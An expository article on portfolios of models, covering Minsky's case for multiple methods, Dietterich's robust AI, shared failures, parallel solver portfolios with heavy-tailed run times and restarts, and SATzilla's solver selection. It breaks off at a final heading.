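# Portfolios of models: running several methods so that one can cover for another's failure

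## What a portfolio of models is and why Minsky wanted several methods

A portfolio of models is a set of methods for the same task, with a rule for running them and choosing among their results. The name comes from finance, where investors spread their money over several assets so that one bad asset does not ruin them. In computing, the assets are algorithms, programs or trained models, and the loss may be a wrong answer, a calculation that never finishes, or an action that does damage. Engineers have built portfolios of logic solvers, independently written programs, image classifiers and, more recently, large language models. All of them assume that the methods will not all fail on the same cases, and that something in the system can tell a failure from a success, or at least make a good guess. Either assumption can be false, and much of the research on portfolios tests how far each one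 holds.

### Minsky's robot

Marvin Minsky, a mathematician and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, came to the idea through work on a robot. In the 1960s he and his colleague Seymour Papert began a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to give a computer a mechanical hand and a television camera so that it could build with toy blocks. Minsky recalls in *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, that the work took several years and hundreds of small programs.

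The hard part was seeing the blocks. Minsky (1996), in *Smart Machines*, says each researcher on the project favoured a particular method. One method pieced together an object's edges, but some edges were out of sight, some had too little contrast, and some belonged to a decoration on the surface. Another looked for whole surfaces by their texture and shading, and this too worked only some of the time. The group decided that no single method would ever be dependable and installed several. The robot became more robust, yet "neither it or any of its modern descendants ever were really reliable". The project behind the idea is therefore evidence that several methods can beat one, and equally that having several does not guarantee reliability, though Minsky gives no figures for either.

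Minsky blamed programmers' habits for the delay in trying to combine methods. They normally looked for one good method and then tried to remove every bug from it, and his colleagues considered mixing methods almost immoral. Minsky thought this approach was mistaken in principle, because a program can be flawless only in a closed world whose assumptions never change. Someone will eventually use a fully debugged program for a new purpose or in a new setting, and new bugs will appear.

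Minsky observed that almost any error will stop a typical program, whereas a person whose first attempt fails finds another way to go on. You can recognise a friend by face, voice, posture, gait or hair colour, so none of these methods has to be perfect. People also learn when each method usually works and when it tends to fail, which is the part of the argument most relevant to designing portfolios. Minsky borrowed from Freud the notion of "negative expertise", knowledge of what not to do. He suspected that some mechanisms in the brain learn when to start a method, others learn to suppress it, and still others learn what to do when two methods conflict. This is conjecture as neuroscience, but it is a clear enough specification for a machine, which would have to manage its methods as well as have several.

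*The Emotion Machine* (Minsky, 2005 draft) illustrates the point with an everyday skill, judging distance. A person can use the known size of a familiar object, the way one object overlaps another, shading, texture, haze, the difference between the images in the two eyes, the focus of the lens, apparent speed, or memory of where the object was. Each of these methods fails in its own way. Focusing works only at close range, some people cannot compare the images from their two eyes, and what looks like a familiar object may be a toy. When an imaginary student objects that two or three methods would be enough, Minsky replies that we hardly ever fall down the stairs, despite making hundreds of such judgments in almost every waking minute, because we have so many techniques. He then asks how we know which method to trust if every one has faults.

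His answer, in the preceding chapter of *The Emotion Machine* (2005), is a sketch he called the Critic-Selector model. A "critic" recognises a type of obstacle and switches the mind to a way of thinking that suits it. If a problem looks familiar, the mind reasons by analogy; if it looks too complex, the mind replaces it with a simpler one; if nothing works, it asks someone for help. Two critics may fire at once, and Minsky lists some ways to choose between them. The mind could follow the critic with the highest priority, the strongest arousal or the most specific advice, or it could let the critics compete in a kind of market. He expected all of these simple rules to fail in complicated situations, so he added higher-level critics to correct the choices of the lower ones. No experiment supports the model, though later engineers built working versions of most of its parts.

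Minsky (1990) had already argued in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* that a system with a single unified scheme has no way to recover when the scheme fails. In the 1996 account he added that with three or four ways of representing a thing, it would be very hard to find one change in the environment that defeats them all. That is an empirical claim, and it went largely unexamined. His own list of distance cues shows how it can fail, because switching off the light removes every visual cue on the list at once and leaves only memory.

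### Acting on an incomplete model

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, took up Minsky's contrast between brittle programs and resourceful people in his 2016 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The published version, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), surveys the field's ideas for building systems that must act safely without knowing enough about the world. A "model" here means any representation of the world that a system reasons with, whether written by hand or learned from data.

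Dietterich argues that this representation will always be incomplete, for two reasons. The first is that nobody can write down everything. The preconditions of an action are endless, which is called the *qualification problem*. For example, a car needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts to start, but it also needs to have no potato in the tail pipe. The consequences of an action are endless too, which is called the *ramification problem*. The second reason is that a complete model would be undesirable even if someone could build it. In learning theory, the error rate grows roughly with the complexity of the model divided by the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an impossibly large training set.

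He then separates two kinds of ignorance. *Known unknowns* are uncertain things that the model represents. For example, a diagnostic program can list the diseases a patient might have and attach a probability to each. *Unknown unknowns* are missing from the model, like a disease that is not on the list. The program cannot assign that disease any probability, even a low one.

Of the eight ideas that Dietterich collects, four address known unknowns, and all four treat uncertainty as a contest with an adversary:

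1. *Robust optimisation* lets an imaginary opponent alter the numbers in a problem within stated limits, and seeks the plan that does best against the opponent's worst choice. The opponent gets a limited budget, since an unlimited one leads to very poor plans.
2. *Regularisation* penalises a learned model for complexity. For one standard type of classifier, the linear support vector machine, the penalty is mathematically equivalent to guarding against small changes in the training examples.
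3. *Risk-sensitive objectives* replace the average outcome with something more cautious, such as the average of the worst tenth of outcomes. In Dietterich's illustration a cautious policy raises that figure from 3.06 to 3.94 and gives up a good part of the best outcomes in exchange.
4. *Robust inference* reasons with many possible probability distributions in place of one. A diagnostic system might, for instance, prefer the test whose verdict further tests are least likely to overturn.

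These methods share a limit: the designer has to say beforehand what may vary. The other four ideas are for the things nobody thought of:

5. *Detecting model failures* means noticing that the model does not fit the present case before acting on it.
6. *Causal models* record what produces what. They carry over to new settings better than correlations do, as long as the causes stay the same.
7. *Portfolio methods* keep several ways of doing the task.
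8. *Expanding the model* adds knowledge, at the risk of adding errors that inference then spreads.

Portfolios belong in this second group because no member has to represent what it is missing, as long as different members miss different things. Dietterich's main example is SATzilla, a program that chooses among logic solvers and solved more problems than any one of them. He also counts IBM's question-answering system Watson as a portfolio, and urges researchers to build systems that understand one concept in several ways.

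A portfolio most often depends on detecting when a model has failed, which Dietterich found hard in practice. To monitor water quality, his team trained a vision system to sort stream insects into 54 categories. It did well on test images, but real stream samples also contain leaves, twigs and other creatures, and the system had to put every image into one of the 54 categories. The team tried rejecting low-confidence predictions. With the threshold set so that the two error rates were equal, the system rejected more than 20% of the known insects and accepted more than 20% of the novel objects.

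The situation has partly improved since then. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, reports that the better detectors work by noticing the absence of familiar features, so a network would accept an elephant with wings as an elephant. He also says that foundation models, the large networks behind current AI systems, now represent nearly everything people know, though their knowledge may be unreliable and does not include what nobody knows yet. Portfolios still have a problem, because members that have all learned from much the same record of human knowledge are likely to have the same gaps.

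### Terms

*Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on the same riddles, ciphers and logic puzzles, taken from a website where hobbyists set problems for one another. If we treat the nine models as a portfolio, each model is a *member*. The *single best* is the member with the best average performance, used alone. Here it is OpenAI's GPT-6.1, which solved 74.8% of the puzzles. *Coverage* is the share of cases on which at least one member succeeds, here 91%. An *oracle* is an imaginary chooser that always picks a successful member if there is one, so its score equals the coverage. The gap between the single best and the oracle, about 16 points, is the most that a real system could gain over the single best by choosing well among these members.

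A *shared failure* is a case on which two or more members fail, and all nine models failed on 17 of the puzzles. Failures are *independent* when one member's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails. The nine models' failures were far from independent. When Sharma and colleagues built up a set of models step by step, the second-best model solved only one puzzle that the set had not already solved, while an older and weaker model added more. A member's value to a portfolio therefore depends on which cases it solves, and its average score can be a poor guide to that value.

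A *selector*, which may be a fixed rule or a trained predictor, picks a member of the portfolio for a given case before any answer is seen. A *checker* can tell whether a given answer is correct. A *monitor* watches a running system and signals when the system is leaving safe or expected behaviour. Both checkers and monitors detect failure, but a monitor has to do so while the system is still running, usually with less information than a checker has about a finished answer.

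The single best method is the baseline throughout, and it is a demanding one. Comparing a portfolio with its average member would overstate the portfolio's benefit, because anyone who can assemble a portfolio could also have measured its members and kept the best one. *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level* (2021) calls the single best the default baseline in algorithm selection. It defines the oracle as the rule that gives each case *i* the method *a* with the lowest E[*m*(*i*, *a*)], the expected value of a measure *m* such as running time.

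### Four arrangements

A portfolio needs a rule for using its members, and nearly all such rules come down to four arrangements or mixtures of them.

**Running several and keeping a checked answer.** The members run in parallel or by turns until one produces an answer that passes the checker. This suits logic solvers well. For example, the satisfiability problem (SAT) asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a formula true, and a computer can check a proposed assignment by substituting it into the formula. Dietterich calls the ability to check answers "a very powerful form of metaknowledge" and points out that ensembles of learned models lack it. With a perfect checker and enough time, the portfolio solves every problem that any member can solve, but the computing time used by the unsuccessful members is wasted.

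One way to use a portfolio is to choose a single member in advance. A selector examines the case, and only the member it chooses runs. The mathematician John Rice stated the selection problem in 1976 as measuring some of a problem's features and learning a mapping from them to the algorithm that will do best. *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* (Kotthoff, 2012) surveys later work. Rice thought the choice of features both very important and nebulous. If the features do not separate the cases on which different members succeed, the selector cannot tell which member to run. The "No Free Lunch" theorems imply that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, and a selector is itself an algorithm, so it can gain on some problems only by losing on others. But people do not draw their problems from the space of all possible ones, and Kotthoff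 finds this theoretical objection weak in practice because most of the systems he surveys improve on single algorithms across a range of problems.

**Combine unchecked answers.** Several members answer, and a vote, an average or another model combines the results. Designers use this method when they have no way to check the answers, as is usual in prediction, so they treat agreement as a sign of correctness. Agreement is good evidence if the members err independently, but members that share a mistake will agree on a wrong answer.

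One model in the portfolio does the work, and another takes over when a monitor raises an alarm. This suits systems that act continuously, such as a vehicle or an aircraft, because they can't wait for several models to answer and can't undo an action. Of the ways to run a portfolio, this is the closest to what Minsky described in people. The alarm has to come early enough for the backup to help, but not so often that the backup is in charge most of the time.

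*Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, divides the field differently, sorting language-model systems by whether they combine models before the models run, while they are generating text, or afterwards. The last group includes the *cascade*, which tries models one after another, mostly from small to large, and stops at the first response that seems good enough. A cascade with a true checker belongs to the first of the arrangements above, while one with only a confidence score is more like switching on an alarm. Real systems mix these arrangements freely. SATzilla, for example, runs two solvers for a few seconds each, keeps any solution they find, and then picks one solver for the remaining time.

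### Three methods, with and without shared failures

A small calculation shows how much the arrangements depend on the two assumptions. Suppose that three methods each fail on 10% of cases, and that their failures are independent. All three then fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A portfolio with a perfect checker fails only on those cases. A majority vote fails whenever at least two of the three are wrong, with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. (This supposes that two wrong methods give the same wrong answer, as they must on a yes-or-no question.)

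Now suppose that 5% of cases defeat all three methods, and that the remaining failures are independent. Each method still fails on 10% of cases overall, so on the other 95% it fails with probability *q* = 0.05 / 0.95, about 5.3%. The chance that all three fail is 0.05 + 0.95*q*³, about 5.0%. The vote fails with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × (3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³), about 5.8%.

In the same example, a useless selector does no better than one method alone, a perfect one equals the oracle, and others fall in between. For switching, suppose the monitor catches eight failures in ten, raises no false alarms, and hands over to one of the other methods.

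| Arrangement | Failure rate if failures are independent | Failure rate if 5% of cases defeat all three |
|---|---|---|
| One method alone | 10% | 10% |
| All three, with a perfect checker | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| One method picked by a selector | 0.1% to 10% | 5.0% to 10% |
| Majority vote without a checker | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| One method with a monitor and one backup | 2.8% | 6.2% |

Detecting failures helps a great deal in the middle column, where the same three methods fail 28 times as often when the system has to vote as when it can check. In the right-hand column, the checker seems to gain less than a percentage point over the vote, but the table doesn't show how the failures differ. If all three methods fail under a checker, the system detects that it has no valid answer and can stop or call for a person, whereas under a vote it may confidently report a unanimous wrong answer.

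Adding a fourth method of the same quality to three independent ones, with all four independent, cuts the failure rate with a checker from 0.1% to 0.01%. But if all the methods fail on the same 5% of cases, adding a hundred more that also fail on those cases can't bring the rate below 5%. Reliability engineers know this limit well. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference paper (Jones, 2025), states that no amount of redundancy can bring total failure below the rate of failures with a common cause. Jones reports that such failures typically make up about a tenth of all failures, and that where they are significant, more than two or three identical units add little. The example above assumes that half of each method's failures are shared. If only a tenth were shared, the three methods with a checker would fail on about 1.1% of cases, still about ten times the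 independent rate. Jones recommends diverse components that come from different makers, use different technologies, and don't share power, control or location.

For language models, the floor on a portfolio's error rate can be measured. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems in one set of competition mathematics. A selector, vote or cascade returns one member's answer, so it must also fail on those problems. The estimate rests on only 17 such problems, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a faulty answer key may explain some of the shared failures. Still, if the models failed independently, there would be almost no problems that all 67 missed.

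Chen also proves that this floor cannot be determined from the usual measure of diversity, the correlation between the failures of each pair of members. In the version of the three-method example with shared failures, each pair fails together on about 5.3% of cases. If that figure and each method's 10% failure rate stay fixed, the rate at which all three fail can still be anywhere from 0.5% to 5.3%, depending on whether the overlaps between pairs fall on the same cases or on different ones. At the low end, a portfolio with a checker would fail on only 0.5% of cases, while a majority vote among the same three methods would fail on 14.7%, which is worse than any one of them alone.

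## Running several solvers at once to avoid very long runs

Programs that solve logic puzzles, timetables and similar search problems usually fail by taking too long, and seldom by giving wrong answers. A solver may finish one problem in a second and run for days on another that looks much the same, and you can't tell while it runs whether it is about to finish. A portfolio can run several solvers at once and keep the first answer. This saves computing time overall if the long runs it avoids would have taken more time than the extra solvers use.

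### Running time as a financial risk

Investors compare assets by their expected return and their risk, which is usually measured as the variance of the return. In *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems*, Huberman, Lukose and Hogg (1997) compared algorithms in the same way, with speed as the return and the variance of the running time as the risk. They reported that a combination of algorithms could be "unequivocally preferable to any of the component algorithms", meaning both faster on average and more predictable.

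The method applies to *Las Vegas algorithms*, which make random choices, always give a correct answer when they stop, and take a different time on each run. Huberman and Lukose, in *Method and system for efficiently allocating resources for solving computationally hard problems*, a patent, describe two of them sharing one processor. The first gets a fraction *f*₁ of the processor's time and the second gets the rest, *f*₂. An algorithm that needs *T*₁ seconds alone now needs *T*₁/*f*₁, and the portfolio stops as soon as either finishes:

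*T* = min(*T*₁/*f*₁, *T*₂/*f*₂)

If the two running times are independent, P(*T* > *t*) = P(*T*₁ > *f*₁*t*) × P(*T*₂ > *f*₂*t*). This formula gives the average time and the risk for every split. Some splits are plainly bad, because another split is both faster on average and less risky. The rest form what finance calls the *efficient frontier*, where lowering the average time means accepting more risk.

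Splitting money between two equally good assets lowers an investor's risk but leaves the expected return unchanged, because the investor receives the weighted sum of the returns. A portfolio of solvers can also improve the average, because it takes only as long as the first solver to finish. Suppose that method A takes 1 second on half of its runs and 1,000 seconds on the other half, at random. Alone it averages 500.5 seconds. Two copies with equal shares of the processor average 501.5 seconds, because both are slow a quarter of the time and then take 2,000 seconds. If the second copy gets just 3% of the processor and the first gets the rest, the average falls to about 267 seconds. The first copy runs almost as fast as it would alone, and when it has a slow run, the second has an even chance of finishing after 33 seconds.

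Huberman and Lukose found a similarly lopsided optimum when colouring 100 linked points with three colours so that no two linked points had the same colour. They ran one randomised search many times to measure its running times, then calculated how two copies sharing the computing time would perform. The efficient splits gave one copy between 1.3% and 6% of the time and improved performance by about 30%. They then applied the 1.3% split to twenty other random graphs without first measuring running times on them. Speed improved by 22% on average and risk fell by 10%. This second test is small but fairer, because nobody can measure the running times of a problem before solving it.

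Running several solvers at once helps less when their run times are positively correlated, just as other portfolios help less when their methods fail together. In a simple model by Huberman and Lukose, two algorithms whose run times had a strong positive correlation did hardly better together than one alone. A pair with negatively correlated times did better than an independent pair, because each algorithm was fast where the other was slow.

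### Copies of one algorithm or a mixture

With several processors, a designer can run copies of one algorithm with different random choices, or different algorithms, or both. In *Algorithm Portfolio Design*, first presented in 1997, Gomes and Selman (2013) worked out which choice is best for completing Latin squares. A Latin square is a grid of *N* rows and *N* columns in which each of *N* symbols appears once in every row and once in every column. The program starts with some cells filled in and has to complete the grid or show that it can't be completed. These problems are hardest when about 42% of the cells are filled in advance. Timetabling has much the same structure.

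The programs were all backtracking searches, which fill one cell after another and go back to an earlier choice when they get stuck. At each step, they filled the cell with the fewest symbols still available. They differed in how they broke ties between cells and in whether they tried symbols in a fixed or random order. One version broke ties with a rule named after Brélaz, which favors cells that constrain many other empty cells, and tried symbols in a fixed order. Another reversed this tie-breaking rule and tried symbols in a random order.

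Gomes and Selman ran each version 10,000 times on an empty grid of 20 rows and counted the backtracks. The Brélaz version was more likely to finish within about five backtracks. Beyond that point the reversed version was ahead, and it finished about 80% of its runs within 15. Neither was better throughout, which is the situation in which a mixture might help. From the measured curves they calculated how mixtures would perform. If *n*₁ processors run algorithm 1 and *n*₂ run algorithm 2, the chance that nothing has finished after *x* backtracks is

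P(*X* > *x*) = P(*A*₁ > *x*)^*n*₁ × P(*A*₂ > *x*)^*n*₂

With two processors, the best choice was two copies of the reversed version, which had both the lowest average and the lowest risk. With five, replacing two of the reversed copies with Brélaz copies improved the average but slightly raised the risk. With twenty, the best choice was twenty copies of the Brélaz version. Among so many copies, at least one is likely to get lucky early, so an algorithm's good chance of finishing early matters more than its poor chance of finishing later. With two copies, both may well start badly, so the algorithm's later performance matters.

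The mixture was therefore the best choice only at five processors, and only for someone who cared more about the average than about risk. On many problems, Gomes and Selman found no benefit from mixing. Once 20% or more of the cells were filled in, the reversed version was ahead at every point of the curve. Mixing can't help then because, by the formula, replacing any other copy with the leading algorithm lowers P(*X* > *x*) for every *x*.

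So different random choices were worth more in this experiment than different algorithms. I would not generalise far from it, though.

 The four programs were variants of one search procedure, and the results for mixtures come from calculation on a single problem.

### Heavy tails

Extra copies help so much because the running times of a backtracking search can vary enormously, even on one problem. Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997), in *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, believed they were the first to find heavy-tailed distributions in pure computation. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000), in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, measured them in several kinds of problem. On one Latin square of 11 rows, half of 10,000 runs finished after at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still going after 100,000 backtracks. On a school timetable,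 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had not finished after a million. The average running time kept changing as they added runs, because an occasional run was long enough to shift it.

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of a run longer than *t* falls only as a power of *t*:

P(*T* > *t*) ≈ *Ct*^−*a*, with *a* between 0 and 2

If *a* is 0.5, for example, waiting a hundred times as long reduces the share of unfinished runs only tenfold. The variance of the running time is infinite when *a* is below 2, and the average is infinite too when *a* is 1 or less. Gomes and colleagues estimated *a* for eight combinations of problem and solver and got values from 0.10 to 0.67, all low enough to make the average infinite. A real search has only finitely many possibilities to try, so its average is actually finite. But the number of possibilities grows exponentially with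 the size of the problem, and runs rarely get near that number.

Now suppose that *N* independent runs start together. The fastest of them takes longer than *t* only if all of them do:

P(fastest > *t*) = P(*T* > *t*)^*N* ≈ *C*^*N* *t*^−*Na*

With *N* runs, the exponent rises from *a* to *Na*. Gomes and colleagues estimated *a* at 0.36 for a solver named Satz on a problem of planning package deliveries by truck and aeroplane. Under this model, three runs give an exponent of 1.08 and a finite average solving time, and six give an exponent of 2.16 and a finite variance as well. The runs can share one processor. If they take turns, each gets *t*/*N* seconds by time *t*, which changes the constant in the formula but not the exponent.

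Gomes and colleagues suggest that a few *critical variables* cause the long runs. In a timetable, once a handful of awkward classes have their slots, the rest are easy to schedule. A search that settles those classes first finishes quickly, but one that starts with unimportant classes may make an early choice that rules out every solution, then try an exponential number of arrangements before it revisits that choice. Better search methods make the tail lighter but don't remove it. On the package problem, a solver that analyses the reasons for its dead ends still had a tail exponent of 0.67.

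They found no heavy tails on problems without a solution, presumably because the search then has to rule out every possibility, so a lucky start can't shorten it. They also found none when they used local search, which repeatedly adjusts a complete but faulty assignment, on the package problem.

### Restarts

A single processor can get much of the same benefit by abandoning a long run and starting again with new random choices. Suppose a run finishes within a cutoff of *c* backtracks with probability *p*. The chance that the problem is still unsolved after *k* such runs is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially, so the total run time no longer has a heavy tail. The average total work is the average work per run divided by *p*.

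The choice of cutoff matters a great deal. On the package problem with Satz, Gomes and colleagues got these averages:

| Cutoff, in backtracks | Share of runs that succeed | Average total backtracks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

At the best cutoff in the table, more than 99% of runs fail. Each run is so short that a hundred failures take little time, whereas with a long cutoff a few bad runs use up most of the time.

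With restarts, the solution time for the package problem fell from 108 minutes to 95 seconds. A circuit-design problem that Satz had not solved in 24 hours took 165 seconds. On a block-stacking problem, where Gomes and colleagues saw no sign of a heavy tail, the time fell only from 30 minutes to 23. These comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit of restarts, because the researchers chose the cutoff, where possible, by first running the search 10,000 times on the same problem. But they report that good cutoffs tend to be similar for problems of the same kind, so experience with old problems can help in choosing cutoffs for new ones. Wörz and Lorenz have since proved that restarts are useful for all algorithms with long-tailed running times.

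Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman worked out in 1993 what to do when nobody knows the distribution. If the distribution is known, repeating one fixed cutoff is optimal. If it is unknown, they proposed runs of these lengths, in some unit of time:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

After every two unsuccessful runs of the same length, the schedule adds a run of twice that length. The first seven runs spend four units of time on runs of length 1, four on length 2 and four on length 4, and this balance returns each time a new longest run is complete. Each run length, or cutoff, therefore gets an equal share of the time. The number of different cutoffs grows only with the logarithm of the time spent, so the schedule's average time exceeds that of the best fixed cutoff by at most a logarithmic factor. No schedule chosen without knowing the distribution can improve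 on this by more than a constant factor. Gomes and colleagues found that the schedule often converged too slowly in practice.

All of this assumes that a restart gives the search a fresh chance. If a bad setting caused the long run and the restart keeps that setting, the next run will probably be long too. Maurer, Hogg and Huberman analyse this case for quantum algorithms in *Quantum portfolios*, though their inequality is general. Let *p* be the chance that one trial succeeds, which depends on a setting picked at random. Keeping the first setting takes E[1/*p*] trials on average, while picking a new setting for each trial takes 1/E[*p*], which is never more. For instance, if half the settings succeed on 50% of trials and half on 1%, keeping the first setting takes an average of 51 trials and picking a new one each time takes about 4.

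### Sharing time among different methods

Sometimes the difficulty lies in the problem itself, and a method that is slow on it will be slow on every run. Restarting that method or running more copies of it then doesn't help, and the portfolio needs a different method. It may not be obvious which one, but alternating among all of them limits the time lost on the slow ones.

If *n* methods share a processor equally and the fastest would take *t*\* seconds alone, then every method has run for *t*\* seconds when the fastest finishes. The portfolio therefore takes *nt*\* seconds, which is *n* times as long as the fastest method alone. If the methods instead take turns of *s* seconds each, the fastest finishes during its ⌈*t*\*/*s*⌉th turn, so the total is at most *ns*⌈*t*\*/*s*⌉ seconds, which is less than *n*(*t*\* + *s*).

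The guarantee holds for every problem, without assumptions about probabilities or independence, provided that switching between methods takes no time and the methods don't slow each other down, for example by competing for memory. It compares the portfolio with the fastest method on each problem, so it doesn't ensure that the portfolio beats the single best method on average.

Suppose method A takes 1 second on half the problems and 1,000 seconds on the rest, and method B always takes 300 seconds.

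| Strategy | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|
| A alone | 500.5 |
| B alone | 300 |
| A and B with equal shares of one processor | 301 |
| A for 1 second, then B if A has not finished | 151 |
| An oracle that always picks the faster method | 150.5 |
| A, restarted every second, if each run has a fresh chance | 2 |
| A, restarted every second, if the problem fixes its time | never finishes on half the problems |

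With equal shares, A finishes the easy problems after 2 seconds and B finishes the others after 600. That is twice the oracle's time, as the guarantee allows, and slightly worse than using B alone. On two processors, the same portfolio would take 150.5 seconds on average and use 301 seconds of computing time. Trying A first does much better because it uses the fact that a run of A that hasn't finished after 1 second will take very much longer. A system could also try to predict the faster method from features of the problem.

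The last two rows describe the same strategy and differ only in whether chance or the problem itself causes A's long runs. If each run has an even chance of finishing in 1 second, A needs two runs on average. The schedule of Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman would average about 2.2 seconds even when the right cutoff is unknown, provided that its shortest run lasts 1 second. If the problem determines A's running time, every restart on a hard problem repeats the same failure. Before relying on restarts, a designer can run A several times on the same problem with different random choices to see whether the times vary.

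### Parallel portfolios in current solvers

Now that ordinary computers have many processor cores, a portfolio can use cores that would otherwise be idle. The main alternative is to divide one search among the cores. Gent, McCreesh and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Literature on Parallel Constraint Solving*, use Amdahl's law to explain the limit on this. If a tenth of the work can't be divided, the speed-up can never exceed ten, however many cores there are. A portfolio doesn't need to divide the work, since each core runs a complete solver, but it gains only to the extent that the solvers' running times differ. Gent and colleagues reviewed both approaches and concluded that the field was still "far from a general solution" and could offer little overall guidance.

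CP-SAT, a free solver from Google for scheduling and other problems with whole-number variables, runs a portfolio of strategies when it has several cores, with a different one on each. Some strategies search the whole problem, with more or less use of linear programming, and one of them restarts often. Others take a good solution and try to improve it by changing only part of it. The strategies exchange solutions and bounds while they run. Huberman and Lukose had proposed a similar exchange for graph colouring, in which one search would leave partial colourings in a common memory as hints for another.

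Exchanging results can make a portfolio faster than any of its members. To finish an optimisation problem, a solver has to find the best solution and prove there is no better one. One strategy may be good at finding solutions and another at proving bounds, and together they can finish a problem on which each alone would run for a very long time. The *n*-times guarantee doesn't include this gain, because it assumes the methods work separately.

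CP-SAT has repeatedly won gold medals in the MiniZinc Challenge, a yearly competition for constraint solvers that has a category for parallel search. The medals reflect the whole program, including how it simplifies a problem before searching, so they don't measure how much the portfolio contributes. A direct test would compare the portfolio's solving times with those of copies of CP-SAT's best single strategy, run on the same number of cores with different random choices.

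## How SATzilla chooses a solver for each problem

A portfolio that runs all of its solvers uses most of its computing time on solvers that don't finish first. If a problem's features can predict which solver will be fast, a selector can run only that solver. SATzilla, a program from the University of British Columbia, selects solvers this way for the satisfiability problem.

A small formula shows what the solvers have to do:

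(*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or *c*) and (not *b* or not *c*)

Each bracket is a *clause*, and a solution must make at least one entry in every clause true. Here *a* and *c* can be true and *b* false. The next formula has no solution, because each of the four ways to set *a* and *b* makes one clause false:

(*a* or *b*) and (*a* or not *b*) and (not *a* or *b*) and (not *a* or not *b*)

A formula with *n* variables has 2^*n* possible settings, far too many to try when *n* is in the thousands. Some SAT solvers use backtracking, also called *tree search*. Others use local search, which finds some solutions very fast but can never show that a formula has none.

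### Rice's selection problem

Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues (2015) give the modern form of the problem that Rice posed in 1976 in their paper on *ASlib*, a library of recorded solver runs for testing selectors. Problems *i* come from a distribution *D*, and *m*(*i*, *a*) measures how well an algorithm *a* from a given set does on problem *i*. The task is to find a rule *s* that assigns an algorithm *s*(*i*) to each problem so that the expected value of *m*(*i*, *s*(*i*)) over *D* is as good as possible. The time spent measuring a problem's features counts against the rule. The rule's performance also depends on *D*, so a rule that is excellent for one mix of problems may be poor for another.

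Always running the single best solver is the special case in which *s*(*i*) is the same for every problem. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) call this "winner-take-all" in *SATzilla* and object that it leads people to neglect solvers that do badly on average but very well on particular problems.

### From a formula to a choice

The version of SATzilla that competed in 2007 handles a new formula like this:

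1. It runs two *pre-solvers*, a tree-search solver named March_dl04 for 5 seconds and then a local search solver named SAPS for 2 seconds. Many formulas go no further.
2. It computes 48 features of the formula.
3. For each solver in the portfolio, it predicts the running time from the features.
4. It runs the solver with the shortest predicted time. If that solver crashes, the solver with the next-shortest prediction takes over.

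If the features take more than 60 seconds to compute, SATzilla skips the prediction and runs a fixed backup solver.

Xu and colleagues chose SAPS as the second pre-solver because its running times had almost no correlation (0.118) with those of March_dl04 on the problems that both could solve after the first 5 seconds. SATzilla computes 48 features of each problem. Some are based on simple counts, such as the ratio of clauses to variables. Others describe how often variables occur and how evenly they appear with and without "not". The features that take longest to compute come from running a tree search and two local searches for about a second each and recording their progress.

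The prediction is a ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a small penalty on large coefficients. Let Φ be a table with one row of features for each training problem, including products of pairs of features, and let *y* be the logarithms of one solver's running times on those problems. The coefficients are

*w* = (δ*I* + ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ*y*, with δ = 0.001

and the predicted logarithm for a new problem is the sum of its features weighted by *w*. Without the logarithm, the regression would treat an error of 10 seconds as equally serious on a 1-second run and a 1,000-second run.

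Using the logarithm can make the selector choose a solver that is slower on average, though. Suppose again that method A takes 1 second on half the problems and 1,000 seconds on the rest, while method B always takes 300. If the features can't separate A's easy problems from its hard ones, the selector predicts the average base-ten logarithm of A's time for every problem. That average is 1.5, which corresponds to 32 seconds, so the selector would pick A every time, although A takes 500.5 seconds on average. A later version of SATzilla predicts a solver's competition score directly, and a run that times out scores zero.

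Xu and colleagues stopped any run that reached 1,200 seconds, so the training data also includes runs that never finished. Recording those runs as 1,200 seconds would make slow solvers look faster than they are. The researchers therefore fit the regression with that figure first, then use the fitted model to estimate how long each stopped run would have taken. They refit the model with these estimates and repeat until the predictions stabilize.

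A regression predicts a solver's performance better when it is trained on only satisfiable or only unsatisfiable formulas. Since the type of a new formula is unknown, a classifier estimates the probability that it is satisfiable, and SATzilla uses that probability to weight the predictions of the two regressions. The classifier correctly labeled 94% of random formulas and 92% of industrial ones, but only 70% of those in the HANDMADE category.

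SATzilla chooses a solver by comparing predicted running times, and its HANDMADE version used only five of the seven available solvers. Dietterich instead describes this last step as a classifier that picks one of seven. The difference matters because an ordinary classifier treats all wrong choices as equally bad, whereas picking a solver that needs 11 seconds over one that needs 10 does almost no harm. Xu and colleagues selected the five solvers by trying every subset and keeping the one that did best on separate validation problems. Dropping a solver can help because, when predictions are imperfect, each extra solver is another opportunity to choose badly.

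### Medals and the HANDMADE problems

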